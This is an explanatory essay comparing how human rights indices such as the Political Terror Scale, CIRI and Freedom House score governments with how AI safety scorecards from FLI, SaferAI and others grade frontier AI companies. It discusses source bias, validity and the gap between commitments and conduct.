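# What human rights measurement teaches about rating AI developers' safety practices

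## How are governments' rights records and AI companies' safety practices turned into scores?

A human rights index is a published set of scores that compares how governments treat the people in their power. Freedom House, an American advocacy organisation, began scoring countries in the early 1970s, and academics followed within a decade. They needed numbers to answer questions such as whether American aid went to governments with better or worse records, but no government publishes an honest yearly count of the people its police have tortured. Researchers instead read the long country reports written by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and gave each country a score based on them.

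Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have scored AI companies in much the same way. Most of the companies they grade are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies publish a good deal about safety, including test results, policies and promises to governments, but outsiders rarely see the safety work itself. They read the documents, sometimes send a questionnaire, and assign a percentage or a letter grade. Scholars have debated the rights indices for some forty years and the AI scorecards for about three.

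### From conduct to a published number

Every score starts with conduct, such as a police officer beating a prisoner or a company letting outside experts test a model before release. Somebody writes down what happened. A coder (or rater), who may be a person or a language model, reads that record and uses a written rule to score it on one indicator, a single item such as "torture" or "outside testing before release". Somebody else combines the indicator scores into one number or grade, a step called aggregation, and publishes the result. A mistake at any step affects the later ones, and the people working on those usually have no way to spot it.

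Much of the conduct that these scores are meant to cover leaves no trace that outsiders can find. Torturers work in secret, and AI companies keep their security arrangements private, sometimes for good reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), probably the most widely reported AI scorecard, therefore has no item for what a company spends on protecting its model weights, the files that hold a trained model. The designers of an index also have to choose which conduct to look at, and conduct they leave out can't lower anyone's grade.

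The written record depends on who could contribute to it. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress, lists embassies and consulates, foreign officials, nongovernmental and international organisations, and human rights defenders among the sources for the State Department's reports. Any of them can miss an abuse, and some have reasons to play one down. An AI company writes most of the record on itself. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that it cannot check individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

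Coding requires judgment, even for facts that seem objective. *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data*, an article on how political scientists turn documents into data, uses the number of journalists a government has imprisoned as its example of such a fact. The coder has to decide which sources to believe and what the category covers, including whether to count a blogger or a reporter whom the police hold on a tax charge.

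Anyone who adds indicators together into a single score has decided, knowingly or not, how many beatings equal one killing, a question most people would rather not answer.

Errors can also occur when scores are published. In FLI's July 2026 edition, OpenAI averaged 2.28 on the American grade-point scale, 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The report's results table gives OpenAI a C, but a sentence on the same page gives it a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, which is correct under the cut-offs FLI used for every other company. The error is trivial, but it affects the letter grade, which is the part most people see.

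### The Political Terror Scale

The Political Terror Scale (PTS) is a good index to examine because its rulebook is short and its managers have explained their choices at length. Wood and Gibney (2010), in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)*, trace it to a group at Purdue University that scored 59 countries for the years 1976 to 1983. Mark Gibney took over in 1984, and the project now covers about 200 countries and territories.

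*The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025) defines political terror as violations of people's physical integrity by agents of the state, within the state's borders, in a particular year. The definition covers torture, beatings, rape, unlawful killing, disappearance, political imprisonment and forced labour. It excludes censorship, unfair trials, and executions after legal proceedings that coders assume to meet international standards. Motive does not matter, so police who kill a robbery suspect count the same as police who kill an opposition leader.

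Coders place each report on one of five levels, which the project adapted from Freedom House's 1980 yearbook. A higher number is worse.

- Level 1: the rule of law is secure, nobody goes to prison for their views, and torture is rare or exceptional.
- Level 2: the state imprisons a few people for nonviolent politics. Torture and beatings are exceptional, political murder rare.
- Level 3: political imprisonment is extensive, or was until recently. Political murder and brutality may be common, and the state may hold people for their views without limit or trial.
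- Level 4: abuses reach large numbers of people. Murder, disappearance and torture are a common part of life, though they fall mainly on people who take an interest in politics or ideas.
- Level 5: the terror of level 4 extends to the whole population, and leaders put no limit on their methods.

To choose between levels, coders weigh what the codebook calls scope, intensity and range. Scope is the type of abuse, and killings and disappearances count for more than a rough arrest. Intensity is how often the abuse happens. Reports seldom give totals, so coders infer frequency from the wording. "Isolated" and "few" indicate the lowest frequency, followed by "some" and "cases of", then "common" and "routinely", and finally "widespread" and "systematic". Range is the share of the population at risk. A state that kills a hundred union activists scores better than one that kills a hundred politically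 inactive farmers, on the reasoning that people in the second state can't protect themselves by staying out of politics.

At least two experienced coders read each report and score it separately. Their scores match about four times in five. When they differ, the coders discuss the case, and a third coder decides if they can't agree. Coders may use only what is in the report. A coder who knows from the newspapers that a country runs a secret prison has to ignore it if the report doesn't mention it. *Coding SVS*, the Political Terror Scale's instructions for a related scale on violence by private groups, says that coders are "coding the reports, not the country". This rule keeps a country's reputation out of its score and lets anyone with the same report check the work, but it also means the score can't reflect anything the report leaves out. A coder who is unsure between two levels gives the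 government the benefit of the doubt and picks the lower one.

Deciding who counts as the state can take more thought than deciding what it did. In Yemen in 2019, Houthi forces held the capital and much of the countryside, but other governments did not recognise them. The codebook therefore tells coders to leave Houthi arrests and kidnappings out of Yemen's score, and to count rapes by militiamen aligned with the recognised government. The Political Terror Scale's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* covers similar cases, including Western Sahara and Taiwan.

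An invented case shows the procedure at work. Suppose the State Department's 2025 report on a country called Kestria consists of eight sentences.

| Sentence in the report | Counts? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Police routinely beat suspects during questioning; a local group recorded 140 complaints. | Yes | Beatings by state agents |
| In March soldiers shot dead two unarmed farmers at a checkpoint. | Yes | Unlawful killing by state agents |
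| Courts jailed eleven opposition members for joining a peaceful march. | Yes | Political imprisonment |
| Rebels killed sixty villagers in the northern hills. | No | Rebels are not the state |
| A judge convicted three officers of a murder from 2019. | No | The abuse happened in an earlier year |
| Kestrian agents shot an exile dead in a neighbouring capital. | No | Outside Kestria's borders |
| Prisons were overcrowded and short of food. | No | No sign that officials withheld food on purpose |
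| The government closed two newspapers. | No | Not a violation of physical integrity |

The report describes the killing of 63 people during 2025. For the PTS, two of them count.

The first coder notices that "routinely" is similar to the codebook's terms "common" and "frequent". Common brutality fits level 3, so she writes 3. The second coder sees two killings and eleven prisoners, numbers small enough to suggest level 2. He is unsure between the two levels, so he applies the benefit-of-the-doubt rule and writes 2. When they compare scores, she points out that level 2 requires beatings to be exceptional, and 140 complaints about a routine practice are hard to call exceptional. He agrees, and Kestria gets a 3. If the State Department had written "in some cases" instead of "routinely" and left out the complaints, Kestria would probably have got a 2.

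That 3 is Kestria's State Department score only. The project scores the Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch reports separately and leaves users to decide what to do with the scores. Kestria might get a 4 based on Human Rights Watch's account of the same year. If Amnesty published nothing on Kestria, the project leaves that score blank, but if a published report doesn't mention something, the omission counts in the government's favour. The United States has no State Department score for any year because the Department does not report on its own country.

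### Other ways to score a state

David Cingranelli and David Richards built the CIRI Human Rights Data Project partly to score separately the abuses that the PTS combines. CIRI coders read the State Department's reports first and Amnesty's second, and scored four abuses: disappearance, extrajudicial killing, torture and political imprisonment. Each right got 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 8. Higher scores were better, the reverse of the PTS. For torture, a 2 meant no cases, a 1 meant between one and 49, and a 0 meant fifty or more. If the report gave no figure, coders relied on words such as "widespread" or "routine". Wood and Gibney, who run the PTS and acknowledge that they disagree with CIRI's creators, object that reports hardly ever contain the counts those thresholds require. They seem to be right that coders usually lack the number on which two of CIRI's three grades depend.

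CIRI ended in 2013, according to Binghamton University, Cingranelli's employer. Its successor, CIRIGHTS, relies on student research assistants and covers far more rights. Progressive Charlestown's *Data points to significant US flaws* (2022) puts the number at 72, from torture to the right to unionise, still scored on a three-point scale where zero means widespread violations. The State Department's reports remain the main source, but for some rights coders also use reports from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch or more specialised sources. According to the University of Rhode Island's *2024 Global Rights Project FAQs*, anyone should be able to download the scoring guide and the reports and arrive at the same scores.

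Freedom House uses a wider and looser body of evidence. For its yearly survey, *Freedom in the World*, staff and outside analysts read news coverage, academic work and reports by advocacy groups, and talk to their own contacts. They answer 25 questions on political rights and civil liberties, score each from 0 to 4, and defend the results in meetings with expert advisers. The scores add up to a total out of 100, accompanied by a label of Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

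Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project headquartered at the University of Gothenburg, reverses the PTS's central rule by recruiting several thousand country experts, most of them academics, for what they already know. It aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country, mostly on scales from 0 to 4. A statistical model then combines their answers and adjusts for differences in how harshly they grade.

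### The AI scorecards

AI safety ratings used the same two methods, close reading and expert opinion, almost from the start. On 27 October 2023 the British government published 42 practices that it thought frontier developers should follow, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. For Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues' *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, a team of 15 researchers compared the policies with the list, using a procedure similar to PTS coding. A company got 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for possibly meeting it and 0 for failing, and at least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the available points, and Meta scored lowest, with 48%.

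The documents got longer after that. Companies had begun to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each have one, and four more joined later. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts twelve that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

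FLI, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, published its first index in November 2024 and its fourth, which grades nine companies, in July 2026. For the fourth edition, FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from the companies' technical reports, policies and research papers, and from benchmark results and press investigations. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai).

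The staff sorted all this under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Seven outside experts then read the sheets for the domains they knew best. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and others from machine learning, AI governance and youth advocacy.

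Each expert reviewer then read a company's evidence for a whole domain and gave it one letter grade, weighing the indicators however he or she saw fit. None of the rights indices above works this way. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades into a domain score, and the six domain scores into an overall grade. It publishes the evidence and the averages but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The 37 indicators organise what the reviewers read but get no scores of their own, so nobody outside the panel can work out how much weight bug bounties got compared with outside testing.

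Anthropic finished first with a C+, and no company did better than a D+ in existential safety. The three companies that failed overall were xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, works much more like the PTS. For Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its researchers read only the twelve published frameworks and no other company documents. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each with a checklist and a weight. They gave each company one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% (no mention) through 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 to 100%. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher first marked three of the four groups of criteria, a second marked the fourth, on governance,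 and two others then reviewed everything. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 marks.

The totals run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard that industries like aviation took decades to reach. They also calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that the standard is not the only reason for the low scores.

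| Company | FLI grade, July 2026 | FLI score (A+ = 4.3) | SaferAI score for its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | no framework |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | no framework |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | no framework |

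SaferAI also scored seven companies that FLI does not cover: G42 (24%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The two columns of scores were produced at different times. The SaferAI team finished scoring before February 2026 and used a May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since replaced. FLI notes that SaferAI updated its public ratings again in July 2026.

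Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which FLI says was last updated on 15 September 2025, gives companies percentage scores for what they do to avert catastrophic risks. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which introduced the current version, he wrote that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" but thinks they are much better than nothing, and that he sees the site mostly as a collection of information. The Seoul Commitment Tracker is a set of report cards on whether companies kept the promise they made at the summit. Its publisher, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025), announced on 19 February 2025 that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept it.

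The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure by companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose AI models that other products build on). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including where the training data came from, how much energy training used and whether the company protects whistleblowers. The researchers asked companies to submit their own transparency reports, and seven did. For the other six, the researchers gathered the material by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

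### Validity, reliability and bias

A score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. The Soviet Union got a 2 or a 3 on the PTS in every year of the early 1980s, about the middle of the scale. Wood and Gibney do not think this was a coding error. The Soviet state had terrorised its population in earlier decades and watched it closely ever since, so it no longer needed much open violence. Its 2 in 1984 may well be an accurate measure of state violence that year, but it badly understates repression. IBM's 95 for transparency has the same weakness if anyone reads it as a safety grade. FLI's governance and accountability domain has a milder form of the problem, because three of its four indicators are about whistleblowing, and a company could have a superb whistleblowing policy but a board with no power to stop a release.

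Scores are reliable if a second coder with the same evidence, or the same coder a month later, would give the same answer. PTS's use of two coders, SaferAI's published reasoning and CIRIGHTS's downloadable guide all help make scores reliable. FLI deliberately gives up some reliability because it wants reviewers to use their judgement about what matters most, and it acknowledges that this tends to make them less consistent with one another. Reliable scores can still be invalid, since two coders can agree about a report that omits the country's worst prison because its author never heard of it.

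Bias is error that leans in one direction, so averaging over many countries does not remove it. Coders' careless mistakes roughly cancel in such an average, because they make some scores too high and others too low. The benefit-of-the-doubt rule in the PTS is a small bias in favour of governments, which its designers chose openly. The source reports can introduce a larger one. PTS coders treat these reports as accurate and complete, so any slant in them should appear in the scores, as Wood and Gibney accept.

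It is harder to tell whether the SaferAI ratings are too high or too low overall. Raters who read only frameworks will underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that writes a good policy but doesn't follow it. The overall bias depends on which kind of company is more common, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits.

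| Scorecard | Who scores | From what | Scale | Coverage or last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Terror Scale | At least two coders per report | Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and State Department reports, scored separately | 1 to 5, higher is worse | 1976 to 2024 |
| CIRI | Trained coders | State Department reports first, Amnesty second | 0 to 2 on each of four abuses, total 0 to 8, higher is better | Ended 2013 |
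| CIRIGHTS | Student research assistants and data specialists | State Department reports, with others for some rights | 0 to 2 per right, higher is better | From 1981 |
| Freedom House | Analysts, with expert advisers | News, research, advocacy reports, contacts | 0 to 4 on 25 questions, total out of 100, higher is better | Yearly |
| V-Dem | Country experts, ideally five or more per question | Their own knowledge | Mostly 0 to 4, then a statistical model | Yearly |
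| FLI AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Public documents, benchmarks, press, company survey | Letter per domain, averaged | July 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | Four researchers in the published study | Safety frameworks only | 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Mainly public information | Percentages | September 2025 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | Companies' published policies | Report-card grades | Announced February 2025 |
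| Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers | Company transparency reports and public information | 100 indicators, total out of 100 | December 2025 |

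## Does a scorecard measure promises, procedures or results?

A government can ratify the Convention against Torture and still let its police beat suspects. If an index gives points for ratification, that government's score goes up. An index that only counts beatings shows how bad the problem is, but not whether the government is trying to solve it. The United Nations human rights office addressed this in a 2012 guide that sorts rights indicators into structural, process and outcome measures (CGLJ, *UN Publishes Guide for Measuring Human Rights*, 2013).

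| Type | What it records | Example: torture | Example: outside testing of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the UN's "structural") | What a state or company has promised or set up | The state has ratified the convention and made torture a crime | The company's safety framework promises outside testing |
| Process | What it did to keep the promise | Prosecutors investigate complaints against the police | Outside experts test the model before release |
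| Outcome | What happened as a result | How many people the police tortured | How much harm people did with the released model |

The UN's structural type covers laws and institutions as well as promises, but "commitment" is a plainer name for it and suits companies better.

The UN office wanted all three types because each leaves something out. Ratification shows only that a state has accepted a duty. According to the guide, a count of arbitrary detentions doesn't explain why the state fails to protect liberty. States that ratify a treaty also agree to act in certain ways, so monitors who look only at results miss part of that commitment. The expert committees that monitor the UN treaties endorsed the office's method in June 2008, according to a United Nations (2011) report.

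The UN office did not intend the guide's indicators for ranking countries. It saw rights as absolute standards that relative comparisons would dilute, and it mainly wanted to compare a country with its own past. The AI scorecards mostly invite the kind of ranking that the office was trying to avoid.

### Ratification and conduct

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years to test whether states keep the treaties they join, as international lawyers have mostly assumed. She looked at genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaty generally had better ratings than those that had not. But stable democracies might both sign more treaties and abuse fewer people, so she also compared each country's rating with the one predicted from its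 economy, wars, level of democracy and previous rating.

The advantage then disappeared. For most of the worldwide treaties, ratification made no statistically significant difference, and where it did, ratifiers looked worse than expected. Some of these negative findings are shaky because they depended on how Hathaway ran the analysis. Ratifiers of the Genocide Convention did worse only when she allowed for fixed differences between countries, and ratifiers of the Torture Convention did worse only when she did not. Results for full democracies were mixed. Those that ratified the Convention on the Political Rights of Women had slightly more women in parliament than expected, but those that ratified the Torture Convention had worse torture ratings.

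The study suggests that ratification is a poor guide to how a state behaves, but it doesn't show that treaties do harm. In an article for general readers, Hathaway wrote that the torture practices of countries that had ratified the convention were, on average, nearly impossible to distinguish from those of countries that had not. The ratifiers included Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, all with well-documented records of horrific abuse.

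Hathaway's explanation is that governments get credit for taking a position. A government risks little by ratifying when hardly anyone checks what it does next, and ratifying may relieve the pressure to make difficult changes. She acknowledges that worse abusers may instead be more inclined to ratify, or that outsiders may find out more about violations in countries that have ratified. She contrasts the rights treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions. Outsiders can easily see who complies with that rule, and signing up to it does seem to change what governments do.

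Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, also studied how human rights treaties affect governments' practices, and found a "paradox of empty promises". In their account, governments often ratify treaties for appearance's sake, and their conduct sometimes gets worse afterwards, but the growing legitimacy of human rights also strengthens civil society, which separately improves governments' conduct. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, warned that the treaties may be failing in the most repressive states, where people need them most.

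Other scholars are more optimistic about ratification. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, finds that it leads to better practices on average, and credits this mostly to people with a stake in the right concerned rather than to the UN or other states. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, finds that ratifiers show more respect for rights once he allows for monitors' changing standards. If he is right, the earlier pessimistic results partly reflected how researchers measured conduct. Researchers could debate whether ratification improves conduct only because they had recorded the two separately instead of averaging them into one index.

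### What a clean record shows

Outcome indicators can also mislead. For example, earlier terror had kept the Soviet Union's PTS scores down to a middling level. In Wood and Gibney's yearly figures, the scores based on Amnesty's reports matched those based on the State Department's in every year from 1980 to 1986, so the middling scores are hard to attribute to either organisation's slant.

A government's score for violence can therefore improve because it has become gentler, or because its citizens no longer dare to oppose it.

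An AI company may have no recorded incidents because it has good safeguards, because it has few users, or because journalists don't write about the users it has. Its staff may also be afraid to talk. Reviewers for FLI criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. A company that looks hard for misbehaviour in its own models and publishes what it finds will have a longer record than one that never looks.

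FLI's reviewers disagreed about how to treat a lack of information when they graded whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. FLI's view is that the lack of reports does not demonstrate robust accountability. This seems right, because a company where nobody has tried to blow the whistle has not shown how it would treat someone who did.

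The problem is worst for catastrophes, the main concern of many of these scorecards. Suppose a company had a 10% chance each year of causing one, a risk almost everybody would consider intolerable. It would still have a 59% chance of getting through five years without one (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). This outcome indicator would probably not separate careful companies from reckless ones until it was too late.

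### Sorting FLI's indicators

The definitions that FLI publishes for its 37 indicators make it possible to sort them by type.

| FLI domain | Commitment | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 3 | 7 | 0 |
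| **Total** | **11** | **20** | **6** |

The commitments include the four items on safety frameworks, the two on the text of whistleblowing policies, and signatures on documents such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The processes include tests for dangerous capabilities, bug bounties and safety research.

Some of these choices are debatable. The item on military use covers both what a company supplies to armed forces and the policies that govern the work. The item on serious incidents covers both promises to report them and the company's record of doing so. Counting military use as an outcome, and counting incident reporting and published rules for model behaviour as commitments, would change the totals to 13, 17 and 7. Process would still be the largest group and outcomes the smallest. (These are only counts, since reviewers weigh the items as they like.)

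FLI's current harms domain only partly fits FLI's description of it as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". It includes watermarking, for example, which is something a company does to make AI output traceable. Four of its five outcome items are benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that check, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers honestly. Benchmark scores are results of a sort, but they don't measure whether anyone was actually harmed or protected. Across the whole index, only the items on major safety incidents and whistleblowers' treatment deal mainly with things that happened to people.

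The process indicators seem like a sensible compromise because they cover what companies do and coders can score them without waiting for a disaster, but small details can change how useful a procedure is. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A coder with a yes-or-no item on testing before public release would give OpenAI the point, even though its staff were already using the model widely before that testing was complete.

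### Publishing a framework and writing a good one

Commitments can also earn very different scores depending on what the rater looks for. The Seoul Commitment Tracker counts a company's promise as kept if it has published a safety framework, so Anthropic and Cohere both pass. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the contents of the frameworks, and gave Anthropic 34% and Cohere 8%.

They also name six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published one either, but they had never signed, so a scorecard that only checks whether companies kept their promises would not mark them down.

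Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, among the limits of their approach, that a framework may not match what the company does. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities and test results. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, did not include those thresholds. xAI still scored 31% for its modelling of how harm might occur, the second-highest score in the study for that group of criteria.

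A company can also do more than its safety framework says. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find unexpected weaknesses. The SaferAI researchers decided not to score research papers like that one, partly because they could not tell whether a company still did what an old paper described. They argue that their criteria cover things companies ought to document publicly, so a low mark means that the framework as written probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the marks as a measure of accountability, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know which company is safest.

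The other limit is that the team checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company can earn marks for setting capability thresholds even if they are so high that a dangerous model falls below them. It can also earn marks for promising an outside audit, even if the auditors it hires lack expertise or independence. To catch either problem, the researchers would have needed internal documents and evidence on how well the safeguards work.

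### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded fifteen companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the sixteen companies kept their commitments.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find more, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each, with a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

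| Company | White House commitments kept | SaferAI score for its framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for SaferAI) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | 53% | not scored |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Salesforce | 50% | not scored |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Adobe | 37% (probably a misprint for 50%) | not scored |
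| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | not scored |
| Apple | 13% | not scored |

The average was 53%. (The listed scores add up to slightly less than a 53% average requires, and a score of 50% for Adobe would make up the difference.) The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on meeting such commitments.

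Results varied even more between commitments than between companies. Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace them came first, with 92%. Some companies got full marks for this because they made no audio or image models, but the average was still 84% among the eight that did. Paying outsiders to report flaws averaged 34%. Protecting model weights came last, at 17%, with eleven companies on zero. (The study also gives 22.9% for weights, but that can't be right. The other five companies each missed at least one of the three indicators, so the average could not have been above 20.8%.)

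A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so some companies may have kept promises without saying so, especially on security.

The points are not always evidence of conduct either. All sixteen companies got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Joining a consortium is closer to ratifying a treaty than to sharing information. Only seven got a further point for a forum that shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.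 The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the promises. The White House text commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Almost any company could claim to do this, with almost no way for outsiders to check. The researchers required a company to name such a team and show that the team had resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Under a looser reading, most of the others might have passed too.

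This helps explain how OpenAI can score 83% for keeping its commitments and 33% for its safety framework, since it is easier to keep an undemanding commitment than to write a detailed risk policy.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results can be right, because SaferAI counts only what is in a company's framework, while AI Lab Watch also counts things like safety research and model cards.

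Meta's framework describes scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe and the chain of events that would lead to it. It also gives more detail than DeepMind's about monitoring models after release. DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI gives less credit for these. DeepMind still scored higher on risk treatment, the criteria for safeguards, with 27% to Meta's 20%. The one-point difference in their totals is too small to mean much, but it is surprising that the two companies scored so similarly.

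FLI's July 2026 grades show the same pattern. DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all six domains, but by only one step on the letter scale in safety frameworks (C against C-) and governance (C- against D+), the two domains where most indicators are commitments. In the other four, the gap is two to four steps. As far as outsiders can see, Meta seems much closer to DeepMind in its written commitments than in its practices.

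### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is harder to score. In February it replaced its safety framework and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. A reviewer for FLI described the new version as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause pledges. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

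| Type | Possible indicator | After February | After November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Does the framework require the company to pause, whatever its rivals do, if its models become too dangerous? | Changes from yes to no | Still no |
| Process | Has the company held back training this year to work on safety? | No change | Changes to yes |
| Outcome | Did the company's models cause less harm as a result? | Unknown | Unknown |

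A scorecard that gave the first two items equal weight and added them together would give Anthropic the same score it had in January. That would be misleading, because the delay doesn't replace the promise. A pledge to pause is meant to hold a company back when it would rather carry on, but Anthropic chose this delay. Outsiders can learn little from it about what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

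But a rater who read only the framework would miss the delay, and delaying training is a bigger sacrifice for a company than adding a paragraph to a policy. The process indicator is also hard to verify, because AI companies seldom publish their training schedules and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for when training would otherwise have started. To fill in the outcome row, someone would have to work out how the model would have turned out without the extra six weeks.

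## How do the sources shape the score?

PTS coders work only from written reports, so they can't account for abuses that an Amnesty researcher or an American diplomat played down or never found out about. Careful coding can't remove this error, called source bias, because it comes from slant or gaps in the documents themselves. Slant is easier to study than gaps, because researchers can compare two organisations' accounts of the same country.

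### American allies in the Cold War

The State Department has reasons to go easy on some governments in its human rights reports. Its diplomats have to work with the people they write about, and Congress wanted the reports partly to help it keep American aid from the worst abusers. In the early years officials worried about describing allies' abuses in public, according to the Congressional Research Service, and critics called the first reports thin and lacking in objectivity.

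Nobody has a true count of abuses to check the State Department's reports against, so researchers have mostly compared them with Amnesty's. *How Are These Pictures Different?* (Poe, Carey and Vazquez, 2001) compared the two for 1976 to 1995 and found that the State Department's reports were generally milder, and that they tended to favour American allies and trading partners and to be harder on rivals.

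When the State Department's report on a US ally is more favourable than Amnesty's, either report could be slanted. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009), in *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*, used the end of the Cold War to find out which was. If the State Department had been protecting allies because it needed them against the Soviet Union, it should have stopped when the Soviet Union collapsed. A follow-up, *Watchdog or Lapdog?* (Qian and Yanagizawa 2010), plotted the PTS scores year by year. In the scores based on State Department reports, allies did better than other countries until the Cold War ended, and then the difference disappeared at once. In the scores based on Amnesty's reports, the two groups were similar throughout. Since the change was in the State Department's scores, the slant was probably in its reports.

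But much else changed around 1990, so the follow-up study added a better test. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate, and a country that takes one becomes more useful to Washington for two years, though its police have no particular reason to behave differently in that time. If the State Department's account of an ally becomes milder when the ally takes its seat, and Amnesty's doesn't, politics is the most likely explanation.

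Qian and Yanagizawa ran this test on 104 developing countries. They measured alliance by how often a country voted with the United States in the General Assembly when the Soviet Union voted the other way. They measured slant by subtracting Amnesty's PTS score from the State Department's. The two scores were identical in 84% of cases overall and in 73% during the Cold War. On average, the State Department's score was more favorable to the government by 0.14 of a level.

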